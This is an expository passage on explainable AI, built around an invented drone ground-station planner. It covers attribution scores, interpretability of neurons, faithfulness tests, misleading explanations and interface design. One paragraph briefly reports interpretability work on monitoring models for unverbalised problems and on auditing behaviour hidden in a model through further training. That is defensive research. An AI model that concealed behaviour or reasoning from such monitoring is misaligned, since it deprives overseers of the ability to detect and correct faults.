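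An operator who asks what happens if the weather clears needs the column for the contact alone. The AND planner would drop the diversion, the OR planner would recommend it as strongly as before, and the averaging planner would be halfway between. The scores are correctly calculated and identical in all three cases, so the operator cannot use them to tell which planner is in use. Another scoring method might not help, because any method that treats interchangeable inputs alike, and whose scores add up to the total change in output, must also give 0.5 and 0.5 here.

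The explainer already computes the missing answer, *v*(contact), to find the scores, but loses it in the averaging. Reporting the joint effect as well would recover it. The joint effect is *v*(both) − *v*(contact) − *v*(storm) + *v*(neither), which is 1 for AND, 0 for the average and −1 for OR. Subtracting half of it from the contact's score gives 0, 0.5 and 1, the outputs in clear weather. But a planner with twenty inputs has 190 pairs and more than a million sets of inputs to run, so software usually estimates Shapley values from a sample. An operator with one specific question does better to rerun the planner once.

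### Models that act over time

The AND, average and OR planners each give one answer to one situation. A planner that flies a mission follows a policy, which chooses an action in every situation, and each action affects the next situation. DARPA made such policies a separate challenge from classifying images and video. Lipton mostly analyzed models that make single predictions.

Engineers often train policies by reinforcement learning, in which the software learns from rewards and penalties. It maximises a discounted total, *r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ and so on, where each *r* is the reward at one step and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later steps count. Suppose a diversion loses 3 points for fuel now and nothing later. Staying on course loses nothing now and 5 points at the next step, when the aircraft has to swerve around the contact. With γ = 0.9, staying loses 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 points, so the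 policy diverts. With γ = 0.5, staying loses 2.5 points, so the policy stays on course. The radar and weather inputs are the same in both cases, so no score for those inputs would reveal that the difference comes from how heavily the engineers discounted the future in training.

Questions about changed conditions also become harder to answer. If the weather clears, the aircraft takes a different route, so it is somewhere else when the contact turns and may need another manoeuvre. To answer the operator, the software has to simulate the flight step by step, including the contact's likely movements, and any error in the simulation carries over into the answer.

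Readable rules do not always make a policy's behaviour easy to predict. For example, an aircraft's policy might have two rules: turn away when a contact is within five kilometres, and otherwise head back to the planned route. If a contact flies parallel to the route at slightly under five kilometres from it, the aircraft will repeatedly turn away and back for as long as the contact stays there. A person who knows the rules can predict the next turn but may not foresee the zigzag, which neither rule describes. A claim that a policy is simulatable should therefore specify whether a person can predict its next action or its whole path.

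Lipton describes one attempt to explain a learned policy in words. Krening and colleagues trained one model to play a game and another to turn the first model's internal state into sentences about strategy. They trained the second model to reproduce explanations from human players, so, as Lipton warns, its sentences may sound plausible without being faithful to the first model's decisions. Only a separate test could show whether they are faithful.

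### Inside large networks

No one can follow a large neural network's computation step by step, but researchers may still find out what its parts do. This work, called mechanistic interpretability, aims to understand the mechanisms by which a network computes (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*). The obvious part to study first is the neuron, a unit that combines many inputs into one number. Early studies found neurons that responded to apparently unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. Many researchers therefore turned to sparse autoencoders, additional networks trained to separate the original network's activity into features that are easier to interpret.

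Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a commentator's short history, recounts that by 2024 and 2025 different teams using that approach were getting different features from the same model, and that the features generally failed to beat simpler methods at practical tasks such as detecting lies. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, described a field that was making fast technical progress but whose work met scepticism or dismissal.

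In 2026 several groups returned to neurons as the unit of analysis. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons describe a language model's computation as sparsely as autoencoder features do, so an analyst need not train a second network. In October, Cammarata estimated in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that about 90 per cent of neurons in one open language model have one main job, if a neuron's positive and negative activity are counted separately. His 2023 project at OpenAI had found about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable in an older model. He calls the essay a working hypothesis and says that the figure depends on what counts as one job.

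In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic in November, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined what each neuron adds to a model's output as well as what makes it fire. One neuron, for example, contributes the name "John" in text about both the password cracker John the Ripper and the Gospel writer. An analyst who looked only at the texts that trigger it would see two unrelated subjects and miss this shared effect. Shone and Dunlap tested their hypotheses by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. In about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. A neuron's output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. Changing a fact usually meant changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented related concepts.

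Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested whether short descriptions of neurons help predict when they fire. Given a description, a second model predicted with 95 per cent accuracy whether the neuron would fire on a passage, but the comparison was with random text, which is easier to rule out than text on a related subject. When the researchers switched off the weakest 92 per cent of neuron activations, the model's average error on text rose by only 2.9 per cent. This average is a poor guide to rare inputs, which matter to supervisors of automated systems.

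Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, is unconvinced for a related reason. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, he accepts that researchers may understand part of what a neuron does but doubts they can guarantee a complete picture, since neurons may do something different in combination. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that he also finds Cammarata's definition of a single-meaning neuron too loose. The disagreement is partly about what the findings are for, since a partial picture can be enough to locate a fault but not to rule faults out.

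Anthropic's priorities have moved towards the first use. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team used to aim at fully understanding networks by breaking them into interpretable components. It now concentrates on monitoring models for problems they don't put into words and on tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, report that using neurons to detect harmful text worked better than keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons also helped an auditor find behaviour that somebody had hidden in a model by further training.

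All these results come from language models, and a network trained on flight recordings may not have equally readable neurons. If it did, the supplier's engineers would benefit first. They might find a unit that tracks the storm, confirm after an incident that the unit was responding to an old position, or check that a retrained planner still uses the contact's heading. A monitor on such units could also warn the operator that the planner is in unfamiliar conditions.

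The operator could not use the neurons directly. GPT-2 XL, a small language model by current standards, has 307,200 of them, and reading their descriptions at one second each would take 85 hours. Someone would have to select the few that mattered to this diversion and interpret them for the operator. As with input scores, the interpretation could be wrong even if every neuron's description was right.

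### Explainable to whom?

Lipton admits that "reasonable" time, in his definition of simulatability, is subjective, but adds that human limits keep the disagreement within a few orders of magnitude. *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* (2018) similarly argues that how simple a model must be depends on its user, but that past a certain size it is too complex for any user. People can therefore disagree about whether a planner with fifty rules is explainable, but not about one with 300,000 neurons, which nobody will simulate.

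Where it is disputed whether a model can be understood, the audience matters. Kong and colleagues divide users into ordinary end users, technically skilled end users (such as pilots), developers, and a group of regulators and insurers. They expect pilots to need detailed information specific to their field, and developers to need detail about the model itself. A developer with an afternoon may be able to trace a fifty-rule planner completely, but an operator with ten seconds and four other aircraft to watch can perhaps check one rule.

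How much of a model can be understood also depends on the tools used to examine it. Hindustan Times reports that Cammarata managed to interpret 1.7 per cent of the neurons in GPT-2 XL in 2023. He has since returned to the model with newer AI tools, and now estimates that about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning. The two figures rest on different criteria, so the difference between them does not precisely measure the improvement. But the network had not changed, so any gain came from the people and tools examining it.

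Bohlender and Köhl define explainability relative to a group and a means of explaining, but the definition also needs to specify the task and the time available. A buyer who fixes the audience, tools, time and task can compare two planners objectively, for example by measuring how often trained operators with ten seconds and the standard display correctly predict each planner's next proposal. If the contract leaves those conditions open, a planner that only the supplier's own developers can understand could still meet it.

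## Explanations: accounts given to someone for a purpose

An operator who can usually predict the planner's proposals may still be puzzled by a particular one. The explanation that would help depends partly on the planner, and partly on who is asking and what they have to decide.

The word "explanation" can mean an account of why something happened or the act of giving that account to someone. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) surveys more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science, and divides the act into a cognitive and a social process. In the cognitive process, someone identifies an event's causes and selects some of them, which produces the account. In the social process, the explainer passes on enough of the account for another person to understand. Software at the ground station might correctly identify the contact as the reason for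 a diversion but display it as a code the operator has never learned. It would then have produced a correct account without explaining the diversion to the operator.

### What people want from an explanation

Miller argues that most work on explainable AI relies on researchers' intuitions about what makes a good explanation, even though the people who understand a model best are poorly placed to judge what helps everyone else. He draws four findings from research on how people explain things to each other.

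People want to know why one thing happened instead of another, even if they mention only the thing that happened. An operator who asks "Why south?" may mean "Why not north?", in which case the answer is the storm, or "Why not stay on course?", in which case the answer is the contact. Software that assumes the wrong alternative will give a true answer that doesn't address the operator's question.

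People also expect an explanation to include only some of the causes. The full causal history of a diversion includes the wind, the aircraft's turning circle and every flight in the training data, but an explainer normally picks one or two causes. As Miller points out, adults can tell a child why a bouncing ball stops without going back to the Big Bang. This selection can mislead even when everything stated is true, for example if the explainer names a storm as the cause but leaves out that its reported position is ten minutes old.

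People find causes more satisfying than statistics as explanations. An operator told that the planner diverts in 90 per cent of such cases will still want to know what about these cases leads it to divert, though the statistic may help the operator decide how far to rely on the planner.

Finally, explaining works like a conversation, in which the explainer considers what the listener already believes. An operator who has watched the storm for ten minutes only needs to hear about the contact. Miller gives an invented dialogue about software that sorts pictures of arthropods. A user asks why it labelled a picture a spider instead of a beetle, and the software points to the eight legs. It doesn't mention that it only classifies arthropods until the user objects that an octopus can have eight legs too.

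A recipient can misunderstand even an accurate account. *GFGE* (2026) describes an analyst who reads evidence through one framework and a recipient who reads the analyst's account through another. An engineer might write "contact: 0.6" to give contact's share of the total score, and an operator might read it as a 60 per cent chance of collision.

Miller focuses on how people explain things to each other in everyday life, but trained operators under time pressure may prefer the same few facts in the same place every time, which would be much less like a conversation.

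### Kinds of explanation

It is useful to sort explanations by the question they answer. The diversion entries below are invented.

| Kind | Question | Answer for the diversion | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | Which inputs mattered, and how much? | Contact 60 per cent, storm 40 per cent | What would happen if an input changed |
| Confidence | How sure is it? | Eight in ten such proposals have avoided a real conflict | The reason for the proposal |
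| Example | Which past cases are similar? | Two diversions last month, with contacts on similar courses | Whether the planner relied on the similarity |
| Contrastive or counterfactual | Why this and not that? | It would stay on course if the contact were two kilometres further east | Inputs that make no difference to this comparison |
| Goal-based | What is it trying to achieve? | To keep clear of the contact and still reach the survey area | How it weighed the evidence |

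A contrastive explanation gives the reason for one outcome rather than another, while a counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have led to the other outcome. Miller defines an explanation as an answer to a why-question, so confidence would not count as one because it gives no reason. The table includes confidence because the operator needs it alongside the reasons.

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, warn that researchers often use "attribution" and "explanation" interchangeably, although attribution only divides one prediction among its inputs. Attribution methods also disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5 (1 would mean that both ranked the inputs in the same order). Much of the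 disagreement comes from assumptions that users rarely see, such as what it means for an input to be absent. For example, Shapley values for the diversion could change if the baseline were an average day's weather instead of an empty sky. Sarpong and Commey therefore want researchers to report these assumptions along with the scores.

### Explaining what an agent does

Attribution suits a classifier, which makes a single prediction. *From Features to Actions* (2026) points out that an agent's success or failure depends on its whole sequence of actions. Suppose the planner slowed an aircraft at 14:02 to let another one pass, then turned the slowed aircraft south at 14:05 because it could no longer cross ahead of the contact. Attribution scores for the inputs at 14:05 would highlight the contact but miss the earlier decision that made it a problem.

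People also tend to explain an agent's behaviour by its goals. *Intention-aware policy graphs* (2024) argues that a list of the features relevant to a single action is not the kind of explanation people usually look for. Miller cites the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between asking "how come?" and "what for?". Planets are round because of physics, while ball bearings are round because somebody wanted them to roll. The operator can ask both questions about the turn. It happened because the contact got too close, and its purpose was to keep the two aircraft apart.

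This kind of explanation is easier to produce when software stores its goals and beliefs explicitly. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) describes an agent that turns sensor data into beliefs, meaning statements it can reason with, and then chooses a plan. A separate explainer can use the stored data, beliefs and plan choices to account for past actions. To explain why the agent will not do something in future, the explainer must trigger the agent's reasoning again to check whether the goal is feasible.

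Reporting beliefs separately from goals helps an operator locate a fault. When the weather feed froze, the planner's goal of avoiding the storm was sensible, but its belief about the storm's position was wrong. An operator who sees both can check the belief against other weather data.

A learned planner may have no stored goals to report. Someone who says it "wants" to keep clear of contacts is inferring a goal from its behaviour, and the inference could be wrong. One way to test the inference is to use the supposed goal to predict what the planner will do in new situations, and then run the planner in them.

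### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output, and plausible if people find it convincing. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that researchers often conflate the two and that each can occur without the other. A text generator trained to imitate people's explanations, like the one Krening and colleagues built for a game-playing model, may be plausible without being faithful. Conversely, if a faulty fuel reading led the planner to turn south, a faithful explanation would be that the aircraft is almost out of fuel. An operator looking at a full fuel gauge would find this explanation implausible, but it would be the quickest way to find the fault.

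Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind for someone such as a judge, who will act on it as a description of the model's reasoning. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) goes further and treats the pursuit of plausibility as an ethical issue, because a plausible explanation supports the model's output whether or not that output is correct.

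An explanation can improve people's decisions without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine an explainer that highlights random meaningful words when a model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with it, because meaningful words would signal a correct answer, but the highlights would reveal nothing about how the model worked. Jacovi and Goldberg also reject asking people to rate faithfulness, because raters would have to know how the model reasoned, and anyone who knew that would not need the explanation.

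They apply the same standard to inherently interpretable models. Researchers had treated attention, which lets a neural network give some inputs more weight than others, as interpretable by design, but later work cast doubt on this. This qualifies Rudin's case for such models. A supplier whose planner has built-in explanations still has to show that they are faithful.

### Testing for faithfulness

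One common approach is to remove inputs and see what happens. DeYoung and colleagues devised two such tests for explanations that name certain inputs as the reason for an output:

- Comprehensiveness = (output with all inputs) − (output without the named inputs)
- Sufficiency = (output with all inputs) − (output with only the named inputs)

A faithful explanation should have a high comprehensiveness score, because removing the real reasons ought to change the output. It should also have a low sufficiency score, because the real reasons ought to produce the output by themselves.

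The two tests can favour different explanations. Suppose a planner's recommendation to divert has a strength between 0 and 1. A contact together with a strong wind that could push the aircraft towards it gives 1, but either alone gives 0. A storm alone gives 0.4, and the planner uses the higher value. With all three hazards present, one explainer gives the contact as the reason and another gives the storm.

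| | "Because of the contact" | "Because of the storm" |
|---|---|---|
| Output with all inputs | 1 | 1 |
| Output without the named input | 0.4 | 1 |
| Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | 0.6 | 0 |
| Output with only the named input | 0 | 0.4 |
| Sufficiency (lower is better) | 1 | 0.6 |

The contact ranks higher on comprehensiveness, but the storm ranks higher on sufficiency. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove that these two tests can reverse each other's rankings, and that each can also conflict in this way with a third test, which checks how well the scores predict changes in the output. They conclude that "faithful" is an incomplete requirement until somebody specifies what the explanation claims, which comparisons bear on that claim and how to combine the results. The setting should justify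 those choices. An operator who will use the explanation to decide when to cancel the diversion needs to know what happens once the named hazard has gone, which is a reason to prefer comprehensiveness.

Removing an input also means putting something in its place. If an engineer "removes" a contact by setting its distance to zero, the planner will treat it as a collision. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) ranked more than 15 attribution methods by how quickly an image classifier's score fell as they replaced the pixels each method rated most important. The ranking changed with the replacement they used, such as black, blur-like averages or noise. They also proved that the best method depends on the replacement even for a simple linear model. None of the existing replacements they tested both removed the information and left a picture reasonably similar to the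 training data. A score may therefore fall because information is missing or because the altered picture is unlike the training data.

Another approach is to damage the model and see whether the explanation changes. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's learned values with random ones and, in a separate test, trained networks on randomly shuffled labels. Saliency maps should look very different afterwards. Simple gradient maps changed, but Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM gave nearly the same maps however much of the network the researchers randomised. These maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model, yet people could easily have taken them for explanations of the network.

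The choice of task can distort this test too. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated it on tasks designed so that each picture contained several objects and only one determined the label. Guided Backpropagation and the simple gradient method both passed. According to the paper, an explainer whose output doesn't depend on the model is still useless for debugging. But passing shows only that the explanation depends on the model somehow, and nobody has a correct saliency map to compare it with.

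Since every explanation simplifies, Jacovi and Goldberg expect that researchers will always find a case where a given method fails. They recommend measuring how faithful a method is for particular tasks and kinds of input. For example, a supplier might show that a planner's explanations are reliable for single contacts in clear weather but unreliable when several hazards interact.

### A misleading explanation that won trust

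In *How do I fool you?* (2019), Lakkaraju and Bastani tested whether an explanation that closely matched a model's outputs could still mislead people about it. They first asked 47 law students which facts a model should and should not use to advise judges on bail. The students most often ruled out race and gender, and most wanted it to use previous jail terms and missed court dates. The researchers then built a model that did the opposite, along with three simplified sets of rules that imitated it. Forty-one of the students each saw either the model's real rules or one of the imitations, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

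| Rules shown | Agreement with the model's outputs | Students who would trust it |
|---|---|---|
| The model's real rules | 100% | 9.1% |
| Imitation using race, gender, jail terms and missed court dates | 98.9% | 10% |
| Imitation using none of these | 97.3% | 70% |
| Imitation using only jail terms and missed court dates | 98.2% | 88% |

The imitations could leave out race and gender because other facts in the records were correlated with them. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that an explanation can match a model on every case and still identify the wrong input if two inputs always vary together. For example, a planner might react to the strength of a radar echo while its explainer attributes this to the contact's distance. The explanation would match the planner's behavior until a large airliner returned a strong echo from far away.

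The gap between 9 and 88 per cent is very large, even for a study with only about ten students per version and imitations that the researchers had designed to mislead. In a follow-up, six other students could question the model through different explanations, and only one trusted it.

More recent work suggests that an explanation can mislead without stating anything false. Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, used a model that predicted that Black men would fail the bar exam and everyone else would pass. Each of 83 online participants saw the model's predictions for eight candidates, with varying amounts of accurate but largely irrelevant detail. Those who saw the most detail, including accuracy figures, charts and profiles of similar candidates, agreed with the model 82.6 per cent of the time, against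 69.5 per cent for the others. No participant worked out exactly what the model was using. The display gave the model's accuracy as 93.7 per cent, which sounds high but is lower than the 94.8 per cent achieved by predicting that every candidate passes. Checking that each fact on the display was true would not have caught this problem, so someone also has to check whether the facts are relevant to the decision.

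Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested a possible remedy. Participants judged an AI system's answers to science and mathematics problems that were mostly too difficult for them to solve, and half of the answers were wrong. Those given no explanation accepted 61 per cent of the right answers and about 53 per cent of the wrong ones. Those given an argument for each answer accepted 75 per cent of the right answers and about 58 per cent of the wrong ones. Those given arguments both for and against accepted 68 per cent and about 47 per cent, which was more right answers and fewer wrong ones than with no explanation. With only 25 people per group, the differences for wrong answers are uncertain. At the ground station, the equivalent would be to show the strongest reason against a diversion beside the reason for it.

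### What is objective and what depends on the person

Two attempts at a formal definition put the word "explanation" in different places. Rosenfeld and Richardson (2019), in *Explainability in Human-Agent Systems*, define an interpretation 𝕀 as a function that returns a representation of the logic of a learned algorithm *L*. The explanation 𝔼 is the understanding that the user reaches from it:

𝔼 = 𝕀(*L*(*R* × *F*, *T*))

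Here *R* is the set of training records, *F* the features in each record and *T* the target to predict. Rosenfeld and Richardson add that two users will probably reach different explanations from the same interpretation. The equation cannot express this because it has no symbol for the user. It would need another function for how each user understands 𝕀's output.

Ciatto, Schumacher and colleagues, in *Agent-Based Explanations in AI*, nearly reverse the terms. Interpreting is the subjective act of giving something a meaning, and *I*_A(*X*), between 0 and 1, measures how easily a person or program *A* can interpret an object *X*. Explaining means producing a new object *X*′ from *X*, ideally one with *I*_A(*X*′) > *I*_A(*X*). To explain a model is to build a second model whose outputs stay within a set tolerance of the original's on the cases of interest. The second model is clear to *A* if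 *A* finds some representation of it easier to interpret than the original, by a set margin.

Suppose an engineer builds a small decision tree that imitates the planner. Ciatto and colleagues would call the tree an explanation and the meaning an operator gives it an interpretation. Rosenfeld and Richardson would call the tree an interpretation and use "explanation" for the operator's understanding. Both accept that understanding varies between people, but they disagree about whether an explanation exists before anyone understands it. Ciatto and colleagues call explanation objective because others can in principle reproduce the second model, here the tree, without knowing anyone's state of mind, though they grant that an explanation's effectiveness is subjective.

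Their terms are more convenient for testing, since a supplier can compare the tree with the planner before recruiting operators. But comparing outputs alone is a weak test. The misleading bail rules matched the model in 98.2 per cent of cases, so they would pass with any tolerance above 1.8 per cent. Rosenfeld and Richardson define faithfulness as similarity between the logic of the interpretation and that of the algorithm, which would exclude the bail rules, but they don't specify how to measure it. It is clearest to call the account the explanation, as Ciatto and colleagues do, and to require that it match the model's reasons as well as its outputs.

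### Is an unread log an explanation?

If the ground station saves a file about the diversion after the aircraft lands and nobody opens it, there is no explanation yet by Rosenfeld and Richardson's definition, because nobody has understood anything. *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2026), which applies Miller's survey to software agents, also cites the psychologist Denis Hilton's view that explaining requires an exchange between parties, whereas identifying causes does not. By contrast, *On some Foundational Aspects of Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2021) defines an explanation as a representation of why an agent took a decision, and notes that people can store and reuse it. But it also says the recipient should find the explanation intelligible and acceptable, which nobody can check without a recipient.

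A file that holds only sensor readings, beliefs and plan choices is evidence from which somebody could produce an explanation, but nobody has yet selected the causes that matter or considered what the reader wants to know. If the file holds a sentence the explainer wrote for the debriefing, such as "Diverted south because the contact was closing and the storm blocked the northern route", it contains an explanation that nobody has yet delivered. A supplier that promises to explain every diversion does not keep that promise by saving the raw logs.

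## Explainable interfaces: delivering explanations during the work

To affect a decision about diverting an aircraft, an explanation has to appear while the operator can still accept or reject the diversion, rather than in the debriefing after landing, and in a form that leaves time to act. An explainable interface is the part of the workstation that selects, times, presents and adapts explanations, and takes the operator's responses.

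### Three definitions and a gauge

Chromik and Butz, in *Human-XAI Interaction*, trace the terms "explanation interface" and "explanation facility" to research on recommender systems in the 2000s. Kong and colleagues trace "explainable interface" to a 2010 study of why people trust computing systems that adapt on their own. In that study, transparency and controllability were associated with more trust, and uncertainty and annoyance with less. DARPA's programme later paired the explainable model with an explanation interface.

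Later definitions differ on how much an interface has to do. One way to compare them is to ask whether each covers a static confidence gauge, such as a dial beside the planner's proposal that reads "80 per cent" and has no controls.

| Definition | What it requires | Does the gauge qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| DARPA's explanation interface | It presents explanations of a model to its user | Only if a confidence figure is an explanation |
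| Chromik and Butz's explanation user interface | The user can interact directly with the outputs of an explainable AI system | Not by the wording, though probably in practice |
| Kong and colleagues' explainable interface | It supports two-way communication and adapts to the working state of both the person and the machine | No |

Under DARPA's definition, the answer depends on what an explanation is. On Miller's view, a bare confidence figure is not one.

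Looking at the gauge seems to meet Chromik and Butz's requirement for direct interaction. They count the transmission of information as one form of interaction, and their review of 91 publications includes many static interfaces.

Kong and colleagues' definition of an explainable interface excludes a confidence gauge for two reasons: the gauge takes no input from the operator, and it looks the same whether the operator is idle or overloaded. Their definition describes a good goal for a ground station, but it is too strict as a test of what counts as an explainable interface. It would exclude a screen that explained every diversion clearly but could not sense the operator's workload. It is more useful to treat two-way exchange and adaptation as features that an explainable interface can have to different degrees, and to let the buyer specify which ones the job needs. A confidence gauge can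 then be one component among several.

The term "explainable interface" is also awkward because it refers to an interface that explains something else, usually the planner. By analogy with "explainable model", it should mean an interface that somebody can explain. A supplier could read it that way and deliver a manual for the interface's controls.

DARPA's term "explanation interface" avoids this problem, but researchers have not settled on it. Hughes, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Design Principles for Human-Centred Explainable AI*, refer to Chromik and Butz's explanation user interfaces as "Explainable User Interfaces", and Cappuccio and colleagues use both forms in one abstract. "Explanatory interface" would be the natural English phrase, but Chromik and Butz already use "explanatory" for interfaces that convey a single explanation rather than letting people explore a model.

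When an explainable interface adapts, its own behavior should be explainable too. For example, if the ground station hides the planner's reasons because a camera-based system has classified the operator as overloaded, the operator may want to know why the reasons disappeared.

### What to show, to whom, when and how

According to Kong and colleagues, an explainable interface can explain a machine's behaviour and surroundings as well as its model and decisions. The choice of what to explain should start from the words the operator already uses, since Cappuccio and colleagues warn that some of a model's inputs mean nothing to its users. Kong and colleagues describe IMPACT, a programme in which an operator controls several uncrewed vehicles by calling high-level "plays" instead of steering each one. A planner that worked this way could explain a diversion by naming the play it served, such as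 continuing a survey while keeping clear of other traffic.

The right content also depends on the audience. In an experiment that Kong and colleagues cite, a robot adjusted its dialogue to what its listeners knew. Experts found the robot more effective and less patronising when it did this. Such adaptation can be set before the mission, because an operator's expertise does not change from minute to minute.

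Kong and colleagues want the interface to adapt to the operator's changing attention and workload, which it could track using cameras, eye tracking, heart rate and brain activity. When the operator is concentrating hard on a task, the interface could cut an explanation down to its key points. But they report that existing methods tend to recognise one state at a time, which limits their accuracy. A system might mistake a long stare at the storm for fatigue and remove the detail the operator was studying. A cautious designer could begin with facts that are certain from the ground station's data, such as how many alerts are open and how soon the aircraft has to turn.

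The choice of modality depends partly on where the operator is looking. For heavily distracted operators, Kong and colleagues recommend sound, or vibration that indicates a direction. An operator who is looking at another aircraft can still hear a sound, but sound can't easily show where two routes cross. Kong and colleagues also report a study by Schneider and colleagues that compared light, sound, pictures, text and vibration in autonomous driving. Light and pictures significantly improved the user experience compared with no feedback, but this finding doesn't show which modality helps people step in correctly.

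### What the operator can ask for and send back

Some explanations can wait until the operator requests them. Chromik and Butz describe a study by Cheng and colleagues in which people could change a university applicant's details and see how a model's admission decision changed. This improved their understanding but took longer. The extra time is another reason to save the "What if the weather clears?" button for a quiet part of the flight.

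Chromik and Butz also distinguish interaction as dialogue from interaction as control. In dialogue, people question a system without changing how it behaves, for example by asking what the planner would do in clear weather. In control, their input changes the system, for example when they tell it to treat the contact as friendly from now on. A mistaken question wastes a few seconds, but a mistaken correction could affect later proposals for every aircraft, so corrections need a confirmation step and an easy way to undo them.

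Operators also give the machine information unintentionally. Kong and colleagues describe methods that monitor how a person relies on a machine and give a cue when that reliance seems badly matched to the machine's ability. For example, if an operator had accepted thirty diversions in a row, each within a second, the ground station might point out that the weather data for the thirty-first were old. All thirty may have been correct, so the software needs some other sign that this proposal deserves a closer look.

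A rejected proposal is hard to interpret unless the operator gives a reason. The operator may have spotted a mistake, or may have information the planner lacks, such as a radio call identifying the contact. Two buttons, "planner wrong" and "new information", would let engineers tell these cases apart without asking the operator to type.

### Explaining and controlling

Kong and colleagues distinguish the explainable interface from the functional interface, through which a person controls the system. At the ground station, the Accept button and the tool for drawing a new route are functional, while the highlighted contact and the "What if" button are explanatory. The explanatory elements help the operator understand the diversion and decide whether to stop it, but stopping it requires the functional ones.

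Explanations and the main controls can share a screen, occupy separate screens, or be combined so that explanations open on demand from the controls. Kong and colleagues leave the choice to the designer, who has to weigh the user's experience, the system's complexity and the mental load. A separate screen keeps the map uncluttered but makes the operator look away from the aircraft. When the operator has only seconds to decide, at least the main reason should appear on the map. A fuller explanation can open on another screen when there is time.

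Combining them creates a risk that the operator will issue a command when they only meant to ask a question. For example, the operator might drag the proposed route north to see whether the planner would still predict a conflict. If trial routes look like live ones, this could send an aircraft towards the storm. Trial routes should therefore look different from live ones and disappear unless the operator confirms them.

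The distinction also helps assign faults. If the operator understands that a diversion is wrong but can't find the control to cancel it, the fault is in the functional interface, and better explanations won't fix it.

### What researchers have built

Cappuccio and colleagues reviewed the choices researchers have tried. They searched three databases for work with a user study, an explanation algorithm and a real or simulated AI system. The search returned 7,084 records, and they ended up with 146 publications.

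| Feature | Most relevant counts |
|---|---|
| Interaction | 95 interactive interfaces, 47 static |
| Modality | 76 visual, 50 text, 6 natural language, 3 audio |
| Field | 38 health, 20 finance and economics, 12 AI and robotics, 4 mobility |
| Intended users | 48 experts in the field, 38 non-experts, 22 AI experts, 21 unspecified |
| Explanation method | 32 feature importance, 28 counterfactuals, 27 Shapley values |
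| Underlying model | 51 neural networks, 5 reinforcement learning |

Two-thirds of the interfaces let users interact with the explanation. The search may have inflated that share, because it required publications to contain "interface" or a word beginning with "interact". The counts also reflect what researchers like to build, which may not be what works. Trust was the most common measure, used in 33 studies, while 14 measured people's task performance.

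Few of these studies cover work like that of an operator managing several aircraft. Only four publications dealt with mobility, and only three interfaces used sound. Most of the work concerns fields such as health and finance, and the most common kind of data was tables. A doctor can often take a minute over a risk score and come back to it later, which an operator managing several aircraft may not be able to do.

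Cappuccio and colleagues identify several principles that recur across the publications. Designers should work with users from the start, let them explore, offer an overview with more detail available, show the model's confidence and limits, and adapt explanations to the person. These are sensible defaults, but some compete when time is short, because exploration, several levels of detail and a personal layout give the operator more to do.

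Hughes and colleagues collected 330 design principles from 35 papers and sorted them into 43 groups. They did this partly because authors often published principles without comparing them with earlier ones, so it was unclear how many were new. They conclude that human-centred explainable AI is a design process, not a technique. For the ground station, that means testing layouts with operators under realistic time pressure.

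### Forty words in fifteen seconds

Suppose the radar picks up the contact late. The aircraft has to begin its turn within 15 seconds to keep a safe distance, and the planner's explainer produces this account:

"The planner recommends the southern route for Aircraft 3 because an unidentified contact will cross its path in ninety seconds, and a storm blocks the northern route. The contact's heading is uncertain and the weather report is six minutes old."

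The account is 40 words long. Assume it is accurate and the operator reads four words a second, so reading it takes 10 of the 15 seconds. Assume the operator also needs 2 seconds to notice the alert and find the aircraft, 4 to check the proposal against the map, and 2 to decide and press a button.

| Step | With the paragraph | With a redesigned display |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the alert and find the aircraft | 2 s | 2 s |
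| Read the text | 10 s | 2 s |
| Check the proposal against the map | 4 s | 4 s |
| Decide and press a button | 2 s | 2 s |
| Total | 18 s | 10 s |

With the paragraph, the operator runs out of time by 3 seconds and will probably skip the check or the reading. The longest text that would fit is

4 words per second × (15 − 2 − 4 − 2) seconds = 28 words,

and that would leave no time to spare.

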